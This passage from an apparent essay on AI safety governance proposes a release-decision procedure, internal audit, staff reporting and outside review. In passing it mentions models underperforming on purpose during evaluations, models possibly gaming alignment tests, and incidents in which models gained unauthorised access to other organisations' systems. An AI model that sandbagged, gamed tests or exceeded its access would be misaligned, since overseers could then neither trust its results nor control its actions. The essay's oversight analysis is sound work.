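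The departures of 2026 are harder to interpret because the public accounts contain less testimony. When OpenAI lost its heads of safety and ethics along with several commercial executives, one source told Axios that people saw the changes as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That source may have had an interest in saying so. The source also gave the same explanation for sales and safety executives, so it doesn't show why any particular person left.

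Anthropic has lost safety staff too, including Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on jailbreak resistance, automated red-teaming and misuse monitoring. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that commentators merged his departure and another event at the company into a single story. Sharma wrote that he would move back to the UK and become "invisible for a period of time", which sounds more like stepping back than trying to stop a release.

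## Setting up the release decision

Measurable findings and thresholds written in advance helped slow some releases in 2025 and 2026, and a company can build both into its routine. The eight-step procedure below draws partly on the EU's Code of Practice and on what OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia have published. No company is known to follow all eight steps, so nobody has tested them together. The time limits are suggestions.

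### 1. Fix the thresholds before testing

Before the first test, the company writes down which results would stop or restrict the release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such rules if-then commitments. Stelling and colleagues describe them as pairs of measures, one for the danger and one for the safeguard. For example, if the chemistry model gives a beginner real help in making a toxic agent, the company might require that no more than 1% of attacks get past the safeguards.

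According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, limits set in advance keep a company from adjusting its risk tolerance just before a release. The EU Code's chapter on severe risks, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also requires a safety margin that allows for tests that underestimate the model and safeguards that attackers get around.

Fixing the tests in advance is harder to defend than fixing the limit. Anthropic stopped doing so in October 2024 because predefined tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. These are good reasons to let testers switch to a better test partway through, but they don't justify moving the limit. If the product lead wants a looser limit, the change should apply to the next model.

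The company also decides beforehand how to treat an inconclusive test. It may, for instance, count the model as over the threshold, as with Astra in August 2026. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model may be underperforming on purpose, staff should either find a test that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper estimate of its abilities.

No list of thresholds covers every risk. Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues studied scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. A company can add a rule for such risks. For example, it could delay a launch for three days if two experienced testers independently object, to give them time to try to show what is wrong. Such a rule might have given the GPT-4o testers' unease some weight.

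### 2. Log each finding once

Whoever finds a problem enters it in the shared register the same day, with the evidence, a first severity rating and an owner. A team that finds the same problem later adds its evidence to the existing entry, so that one problem isn't counted several times. The entry for the chemistry model might read: "One of 200 attacks produced a working procedure. Log attached. Severity: grave. Owner: head of safeguards. Decision due before release."

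The owner has to get the finding to a decision by that date. An engineer on the product can usually fix the problem fastest but has a reason to declare it fixed too early. A safety researcher has less reason to do that but may have to wait for someone else to write the code. The company can make the engineer the owner and require the finder's agreement before anyone closes the entry.

The Code requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions, but lets them gather the records from several places when the AI Office asks. A company can therefore comply without the single register, which is for its own benefit. Nobody at OpenAI escalated the warning about its models in May 2026, and a register entry with an owner and a due date would at least have made someone responsible for doing so.

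### 3. Have safety and compliance rate it separately

The safety team rates how much harm the finding could lead to, and the compliance officers rate how seriously it affects compliance with a law or a promise. Both use the same four levels (minor, moderate, serious and grave) and write down their ratings before they talk. Otherwise, whoever speaks second tends to adjust their rating to match the first, especially if the first speaker is more senior. The Code suggests a similar precaution, called blinding, for people who label test results. There is no direct evidence that this precaution also improves release decisions.

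If the ratings differ by more than one level, the two teams meet and record why. They should not average the ratings, because a grave danger that breaks no rule would then be rated moderate or serious, which neither team believes. It is safer to let the higher rating stand until they meet, although a team that rates everything "grave" can then slow the whole company down. The teams can skip this step for minor findings if both see the list.

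### 4. Fix it, restrict the release or sign for the risk

For every serious or grave finding, one of three things must happen before release: the developers fix the problem, the company restricts who can use the model or for what, or an executive signs a statement accepting the residual risk. After a fix, the red-teamers attack again, because a filter that stops one attack may not stop a similar one.

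Whoever signs off on the release can't waive the limit from step 1. Under the Code, a signatory company may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable by the criteria it has already set, so the person signing off has to argue that the remaining risk meets those criteria. Anthropic's voluntary policy is more permissive. According to GovAI, Anthropic can decide to proceed even if it uses its reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high.

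The statement should include the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, as OpenAI promises to do in its Frontier Governance Framework. For the chemistry model, the acceptance might end if someone publishes a way around the filter or if sales staff want to open the model to unvetted customers.

The main choice is whether one person or two must sign off on a release. One person can decide quickly and can't blame anyone else for the decision. Requiring two, as Anthropic does, stops an executive under pressure from accepting a danger alone, but this only helps if the second person doesn't depend on the first for pay or promotion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Nvidia requires a higher level of approval for higher risk scores. Engineers document the lowest risks, the head of the business unit approves the second-highest level, and an independent committee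 approves the highest. A company could similarly require one signature for serious findings and two for the most serious.

Anthropic also requires its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. Executives in a close race can almost always make that argument, so it makes sense to have other people judge it.

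### 5. Record dissent

Anyone who rated or signed can add a few sentences on what they expect to go wrong and what evidence would change their mind, and this dissent stays attached to the decision. At Anthropic, internal feedback on a risk report goes first to the two executives who approve the report, then to the board and the Trust along with the report. Critics can therefore reach the directors without bypassing anyone.

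Named dissent is more useful than anonymous dissent because decision-makers can ask the writer questions. Anonymity protects the writer, though in a team of six everyone will guess who it was. A company can accept both kinds and promise a written answer to every named dissent.

People can only object to what they have seen. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising the fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and now promises them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic reasonably wanted to protect highly sensitive information as it grew, but the change also reduces the number of employees who could object.

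### 6. Name the person who can delay

*The Law of Stop* (2026) criticises US Executive Order 14409 on AI because it recognises the risks of the most capable models but does not specify who may order a company to halt a deployment. Most companies' frameworks have a similar gap. The release procedure should name one person who can halt a deployment, usually the head of safety, and a deputy for when she is away.

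The head of the governance function could have a veto or only give advice. If she can only advise, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, one executive weighs safety against everything else and answers for the result. She also can't block harmless products for months by being overcautious. But advice works only if the executive listens. A veto doesn't depend on that, but it makes her one of the decision-makers, so someone needs to check her. She may also hesitate to use it if she only has doubts, because a permanent refusal is drastic.

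A limited delay avoids much of this problem. The head of safety can delay a release for up to ten working days without proving that the model is dangerous. She has to say what she plans to find out in that time, and at the end she lifts the delay, agrees on a restriction or asks the board for more time. In the chemistry case, ten days would be enough to repeat the 200 attacks after a fix. The chief executive can appeal to the board but can't end the delay alone. A weaker version, which would let the chief executive overrule the head of safety in writing, suits moderate findings better than serious ones.

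Her power should also cover use inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that no single checkpoint is enough for a model that can call other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs. She should therefore be able to delay a model's public launch, its release to most staff and its access to powerful new tools.

### 7. Set a route and a time limit for appeals

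The head of safety can appeal when executives overrule her, and the product lead can appeal when the head of safety delays a launch. Full boards meet too rarely to hear these appeals, so two or three directors agree in advance to be available at short notice. They receive the original register entry, both ratings and any dissent, and have five working days to decide. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the board reverse a decision but sets no deadline.

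Some evidence weighs against rigid deadlines, at least for tests. Anthropic (2026) reports that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit and that the extra days improved the tests. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly.

A fixed deadline is better for an appeal, because the directors mostly read evidence that already exists and every extension favours one side. They should get one extension only if they name the test result they are waiting for. The company also has to decide what happens if the directors miss the deadline. If the release went ahead by default, executives who want to launch would benefit when the directors can't find time to meet, so the delay should continue for grave findings.

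### 8. Review the decision after release

Reviews can happen on a fixed schedule or in response to particular events. Events are the more important trigger, but someone has to notice them. Scheduled reviews catch slow changes but may do so months late.

The Code uses both. A company must update its report on a model if, for instance, a condition named in its justification has occurred, the model has gained new tools or abilities, or there has been a serious incident or near miss. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If the company deliberately changes a model, such as by adding a web search tool a week before launch, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change.

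The review should also reassess the decision itself. Anthropic does this in its risk reports for some models that staff began using between reports, considering whether the decisions to allow that use still look reasonable given what it has learned since. A company could do the same for every accepted risk and every delay, to learn how often its head of safety accepts too much risk and how often they delay unnecessarily.

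### Invented example: what happens to 20 findings

Suppose testers find 20 serious problems in a year. The chance that someone reports a problem is 0.9. The recipients have a 0.8 chance of understanding a reported problem and a 0.7 chance of escalating one they understand, and executives have a 0.5 chance of acting on an escalated problem. Multiplying 20 by all four probabilities gives 5.04, so executives would act on about five of the problems.

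| Change | Problems that lead to action |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| Staff report every problem (0.9 to 1) | 5.6 |
| Recipients understand every report (0.8 to 1) | 6.3 |
| They escalate everything they understand (0.7 to 1) | 7.2 |
| Executives act more often (0.5 to 0.9) | 9.1 |

With a new hotline for staff, the company would act on at most about half a problem more each year, while executives who act more readily would add four. The comparison is a little unfair, because the chance that executives act rises by 40 percentage points and the chance that staff report a problem rises by only 10. But even if the chance that executives act rose only from 0.5 to 0.6, the company would act on 6.0 problems a year, slightly more than with perfect reporting.

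The calculation assumes that the chances are the same for every problem and that changing one leaves the others alone. Both assumptions can fail:

- Staff who see executives act will probably report more, so the calculation understates the value of the last stage.
- More reporting can overwhelm the people who read the reports. If perfect reporting brought so much extra material that the chance of understanding a report fell from 0.8 to 0.6, only 4.2 problems would lead to action, fewer than before.
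- Executives may ignore the most expensive problems, which could also be the gravest. The count would then look better than the company's safety.
- Nobody knows in advance which 20 problems are serious. A company that acts on 90% of everything will also delay many harmless releases.

A company can estimate its own figures for the last three stages from its register. The register doesn't include unreported problems, so for the first stage the company has to survey staff anonymously or plant a few known flaws and count how many are reported.

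### Invented example: two reviewers with one superior

Suppose two reviewers check each model, and each misses 20% of dangers. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they also share a superior who silences both in 10% of cases, every danger gets through in those cases and 4% get through in the rest. The failure rate is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04, or 13.6%, more than three times as high.

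Adding a third equally good reviewer under the same superior would lower the rate only to 10.7%, while halving the superior's interference would lower it to 8.8% without hiring anyone.

The 4% depends on a rule that one reviewer's objection is enough to stop the release. If the company stops only when both object, 36% of dangers get through even without a meddling superior. The reviewers' mistakes also have to be independent, and they won't be if both rely on the same test report, since neither can spot an attack the testers never tried. Pressure from above probably isn't random either, and is likely to be strongest for the most important launches, which may involve the most dangerous models. Giving the reviewers different superiors doesn't help if both superiors answer to a chief executive who silences them.

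### What the procedure costs

Companies publish little about the cost of delay. Even OpenAI, which called its August 2026 security rules costly, gave no figure for lost sales.

False alarms are easier to estimate. Suppose each of the two reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of harmless releases. If their errors are independent and either can stop a launch, they will delay 19% of harmless releases. In a year with 100 releases, five of them dangerous, they would catch nearly all five but also delay about 18 harmless ones. Most objections would therefore be wrong, and colleagues would come to expect that. Making the reviewers less sensitive would let more dangerous releases through, so it is usually better to keep the first delay short, perhaps two days for a repeat test, and use the full ten days only if the problem is still there.

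Trivial findings take up reviewers' time. Suppose the register contains 400 entries, 20 of them serious, and the reviewers have time to read 100. If they read in order of arrival, they would see about five of the serious entries. If they sorted by severity first, they would see all 20, provided the initial ratings were right. Some ratings will be wrong, so a reviewer should reread a random sample of the low-rated entries each month. Whoever reported a trivial finding can close it with a one-line explanation.

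### A company of 50 people

A small company can keep all eight steps if it scales them down. Three or four thresholds are enough to start with. METR's template already includes a decision-making process, and the register can be a spreadsheet.

A second rating is harder to get when one person handles both safety and compliance. An engineer from another project or an outside specialist can provide one, for serious and grave findings only. The specialist knows less about the product but risks less by disagreeing with the founder.

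Under the Code, small and medium-sized companies can have one board member oversee severe risks instead of a committee, and can have the board rather than internal audit review the process. They still need an executive who supports and monitors the work, but the lighter rules omit the condition that this person must not also run research or product development. It is still worth meeting that condition as far as possible. The founder often both runs the product and signs off on the risk, so someone else should have the power to delay a release.

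Delays also hurt more when a company has one product and a few months of cash. Three days may be a better limit than ten, with a single director hearing appeals within two days. The delay should still last until the red-teamers have attacked the fix, because a company this size is unlikely to have anyone watching for abuse overnight.

### A company that releases every few weeks

The EU's Code recommends twenty business days of testing, which would take up an entire four-week release cycle. A company releasing at this pace needs the full procedure for new models and major changes, and a short one for routine updates.

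OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has much of what the short version needs. Every model it covers goes through automated tests with limits set in advance, and experts examine some models more deeply to check whether those tests still work. Staff can reuse safeguards from earlier releases. A change needs a new review if it makes the old reports out of date, for instance because customers can now retrain the model or download its weights. In unclear cases the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies, which is better than leaving the decision to the product team, because that team has a reason to call every update routine.

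Small updates can add up to a large change. Suppose attacks succeeded 1% of the time at the last full review, and the short procedure allows each update to raise that rate by up to a tenth of its previous value. After ten updates, the rate could reach 2.6% even though every update passed. The automated tests should therefore compare each update with the last fully reviewed version, and a full review should take place every few months whatever the results. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months instead of with each model, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model.

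Frequent releases also make delays less disruptive, because an update that misses one date can go out a few weeks later. The company can let the head of safety hold back any routine update once without an appeal, and involve the directors only if she wants to hold it back again.

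## Checking the function from outside it

People inside the governance function write most of the records that the release procedure produces. Once the functions are combined, one head is responsible for both the safety work and the evidence that it was good. If the board asks her how the work is going, she may answer honestly and still miss whatever her teams have missed.

Anthropic had a gap of this kind for eleven months. In May 2025, it first deployed models with classifiers, which are filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. Red-teamers could have attacked the filters throughout that time and truthfully reported that they were strong. Nobody has blamed a merger for the gap, but a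 merged function could easily have a similar one, because the same people would build the filters and check that they were on.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) discloses the gap. It also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. Claude may well catch errors, but it is the family of models being assessed, so its review is not an outside check.

### Internal audit

Most large companies already have internal auditors, the third line in the three lines model. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues that AI developers need them too. The auditors would report to the board, not the chief executive.

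Schuett thinks auditors could identify practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate view of the risk, and be a contact point for whistleblowers. Giving the board an accurate view is especially important once the three functions are combined, because without auditors the directors hear nearly everything about safety from the head of the combined function or the chief executive. He cites studies that link internal audit to better fraud prevention, stronger controls and better financial results. As with the banks and their risk officers, careful companies may be more likely to have good auditors, so these studies are weak evidence that an audit unit would make an AI company safer.

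He also describes three limits:

- Audits add friction. Testers and engineers have to stop and explain their work, often when a launch is close.
- Senior management can capture the auditors. In one of the experiments described earlier, auditors who might later get a management job moved their ratings towards management's view.
- The benefits depend on whether the auditors can recognise a practice that doesn't work. An auditor trained in accounting can confirm that the chemistry model's log contains all 200 attacks, but she probably can't tell whether they were good attacks.

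Lack of skill is probably the hardest of these problems to fix, because few people can judge an attack on a new model and many of them work for the companies that need auditing. Schuett still calls internal audit an "obvious first step", but accepts that it might not be sufficient.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that a company can audit the model itself, the systems around it, or the way people make decisions about it. The table gives the paper's ratings for each level, with an example question for the chemistry model.

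| What the auditors examine | Example question | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Does the filter stop the attacks it is meant to stop? | Fast | High |
| The systems around it | Is the filter on in every product, and does anyone read its alerts? | Moderately fast | Medium |
| Governance | Could the head of safety really have delayed the release? | Slowly | Low |

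Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but AI companies already pay outside specialists to test their models. Gomez and colleagues see little evidence that anyone gives similar assurance about governance or about whether companies follow their safety frameworks. A company with a small audit budget should therefore start with systems and governance. A systems audit would also have been the most likely to find the contractors' unfiltered chats.

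The auditors can be employees, an outside firm or both. Employees are less likely to leak information, but an outside firm is more independent. Gomez and colleagues favour using both, with a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists as needed. This also helps with the problem of skill, since the company can hire an experienced red-teamer for a few weeks to judge the 200 attacks.

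The auditors' access matters at least as much as who employs them. If they get only policies and organisation charts, they can confirm only that the company has written a procedure, which the board already knew. To find out whether staff follow it, they need interviews, incident records and logs. More access increases the risk that secrets leak, so Gomez and colleagues discuss tiers of access, time limits and secure rooms. An auditor could, for example, read the leaked chemistry procedure in a secure room without being able to copy it.

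They also estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases at once, most of them long after customers got the models. Yearly audits are enough for governance, which changes slowly, but auditors should recheck filters and access controls whenever the company launches a product or changes a safeguard.

Few, if any, AI developers are known to have an internal audit unit that checks their safety work. Google, Meta and Microsoft very probably have internal auditors, since these are standard at listed companies. But most of the safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored did not mention internal audit. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but does not specify who does them or whether the reviewers are independent. The company had filed to go public by late October, as Mowshowitz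 (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. If it lists, it will probably set up an internal audit unit for its accounts, though those auditors might know nothing about safety tests.

### Staff reports

Auditors see only a small part of the work that staff see every day. California's SB 53 requires large developers to give staff an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

Anthropic has published rules for reporting possible breaches of its voluntary policy. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names and can choose who receives the report. The Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the recipients, and at least one other must be an executive who does not report to that officer. If the report concerns the officer's conduct, a board member must be among the recipients.

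Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any problems it confirms, and document both the reports and its findings. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not confirm. This is useful because otherwise an executive could dismiss a complaint as unfounded without any director hearing about it. Confirmed reports that involve a material safety risk still go to the board promptly. The company also promises to protect staff from retaliation and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly.

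A channel like this can fail when safety and legal share a superior. Suppose a red-teamer recorded that the chemistry model gave "a working procedure", but the report to the executives now reads "limited technical detail". She suspects that the head of the merged function ordered the change after a lawyer complained. If she can report only to the head, the compliance officer or a company lawyer, she can't reach anyone independent of the head, who sets the pay of the other two. The lawyer also represents the company, not her, and may keep the investigation under legal privilege, so that few people learn what it finds.

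Under a rule like Anthropic's, she could go to an executive outside the head's reporting line. That would work for this complaint, but not if the chief executive had ordered the change, since the executive she went to may well report to him. Anthropic's rules send complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to a board member but have no such provision for complaints about the chief executive. The board should still learn of a complaint about him in the next quarterly update, up to three months later, provided whoever writes the update describes it fairly.

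Schuett's suggestion that internal auditors receive such reports would solve most of this, because auditors answer to the board. A company without auditors could include a director among the recipients of every report. The board can also test the channel by submitting a harmless invented complaint and finding out who learns of it and how soon. Outsiders can't run this test, and Anthropic can choose whether to publish a confirmed report that involves a material safety risk, so the public can't tell how often staff use the channel or what happens when they do.

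### Reviewing the procedure

An outside reviewer can check whether a company did what it promised or whether its conclusions about risk are right. Anthropic plans to commission a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept its policy's main procedural commitments. The policy expressly excludes substantive outcomes from this review.

Such a reviewer could check, for example, whether Anthropic published its risk reports on time, gave enough employees the unredacted version, and sent the board its quarterly updates. Most of these questions have yes-or-no answers, and the reviewer can answer them without understanding biology or machine learning. The policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

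Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 shows what a procedural review can miss. The company argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. A procedural reviewer would have confirmed that Anthropic had assessed the risk and published a report, and could have given it full marks.

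METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do such research. Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on poor evidence. The same method could lead to a wrong conclusion about a stronger model, and a board that had only a procedural review would have no warning.

### Reviewing the substance

In October, METR again reviewed Anthropic's conclusions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This reassurance is temporary, since the next model will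 be more capable.

The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR based this review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report. The reviewers could find weak arguments in the report, but they had no independent way to find omissions or errors. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR also had other internal materials, written answers and interviews with staff. In October 2026 Anthropic could have vetoed this review or redacted any part of it, but did neither.

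On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

The public did not see more evidence when the reviewer got more access. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. This arrangement may suit a board better than the public, because directors can ask for the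 unredacted version.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Brinsa, a consultant, writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that Anthropic's public report put the speed-up from AI at less than double, while the private version gave a central estimate just below double and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out most of the uncertainty, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission.

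Small differences like this could affect whether anyone outside the company gets to check. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and has significant redactions. One way to cross that threshold involves a doubling of the pace of AI progress, and Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed it. Nothing suggests that the company chose its estimate to avoid a review, and it gave METR access anyway. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time. Still, a company should not be able to avoid an outside review by deciding for itself that its model is below the threshold.

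### Whether the reviewer is independent

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

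Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers exclude some conflicts of interest. Reviewing organisations, individual reviewers and the reviewers' superiors must not have a financial interest in the company. The reviewers and their superiors also must not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there. The rules allow friendships. METR's reviews have been critical enough to suggest that such ties have not silenced it, although nobody can know what reviewers without them would have written.

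The point about authority is harder to answer, because an AI company can stop inviting a reviewer whose work it dislikes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. A board can reduce this problem by granting access for a fixed term of, say, two years and allowing only the directors to end it early. Working with several companies also makes a reviewer less dependent on the goodwill of any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment, examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

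Even a fully independent reviewer may not know how to measure the risk. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a model may have learned to do well on the alignment tests that companies report. She wants the evidence to be open, so that safety standards don't have to rest on opaque judgement. A board should therefore treat a substantive review as one expert opinion, and ask what evidence would have changed the reviewer's conclusion.

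### Five measures a board could ask for

Directors can't read every entry in the register, so they need a few figures. Because staff can improve all the figures below without making any model safer, someone outside the function should calculate them, and nobody's bonus should depend on them.

1. The share of serious findings that changed a release. If 8 of 20 findings did, the share is 40%. If staff then downgrade ten of the other twelve to "moderate", it becomes 8 of 10, or 80%, although the releases are exactly the same. The board should count findings by their first severity rating and have an outsider reread a sample of those that staff later downgraded. A share close to 100% is suspicious too, because staff may be recording only problems that developers have already agreed to fix.

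2. The time from discovery to report. A company can shorten it by dating the discovery from the day a senior person confirmed the problem, or by not looking very hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which this measure would have looked much better than the whole delay. In July the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts to find them, but the search missed some. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident from January, which the company published on 9 September. That is less than six weeks after discovery but more than seven months after the event. The board should ask for both intervals and for how much staff searched. Anthropic later extended its search to about 481 million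 transcripts and found no other case as serious.

3. The share of products and internal uses in which the promised safeguards are running. The easiest way to reach 100% is to leave something off the list. If Anthropic had counted only its public products, the contractors' unfiltered chats would not have lowered its score. An auditor can prevent this by compiling the list from server logs or computing bills instead of asking the safety team for it.

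4. The share of serious problems that the company's own staff found before outsiders did. Giving outsiders less time or access raises this figure, as does claiming afterwards that staff already knew. Anthropic's fourth incident would count as an internal discovery, although staff came across the missed transcripts while preparing material for an outsider. The board should count such cases separately and look at the figure alongside the number of days outsiders spent testing.

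5. The number of times executives overruled a written safety objection, with what happened afterwards. Executives can keep this at zero by persuading people to withdraw objections before they write them down. Zero may also mean that everyone agreed, so the figure tells the board little on its own. The auditors can add an anonymous survey that asks safety staff whether, in the past year, they dropped an objection they still believed was right.
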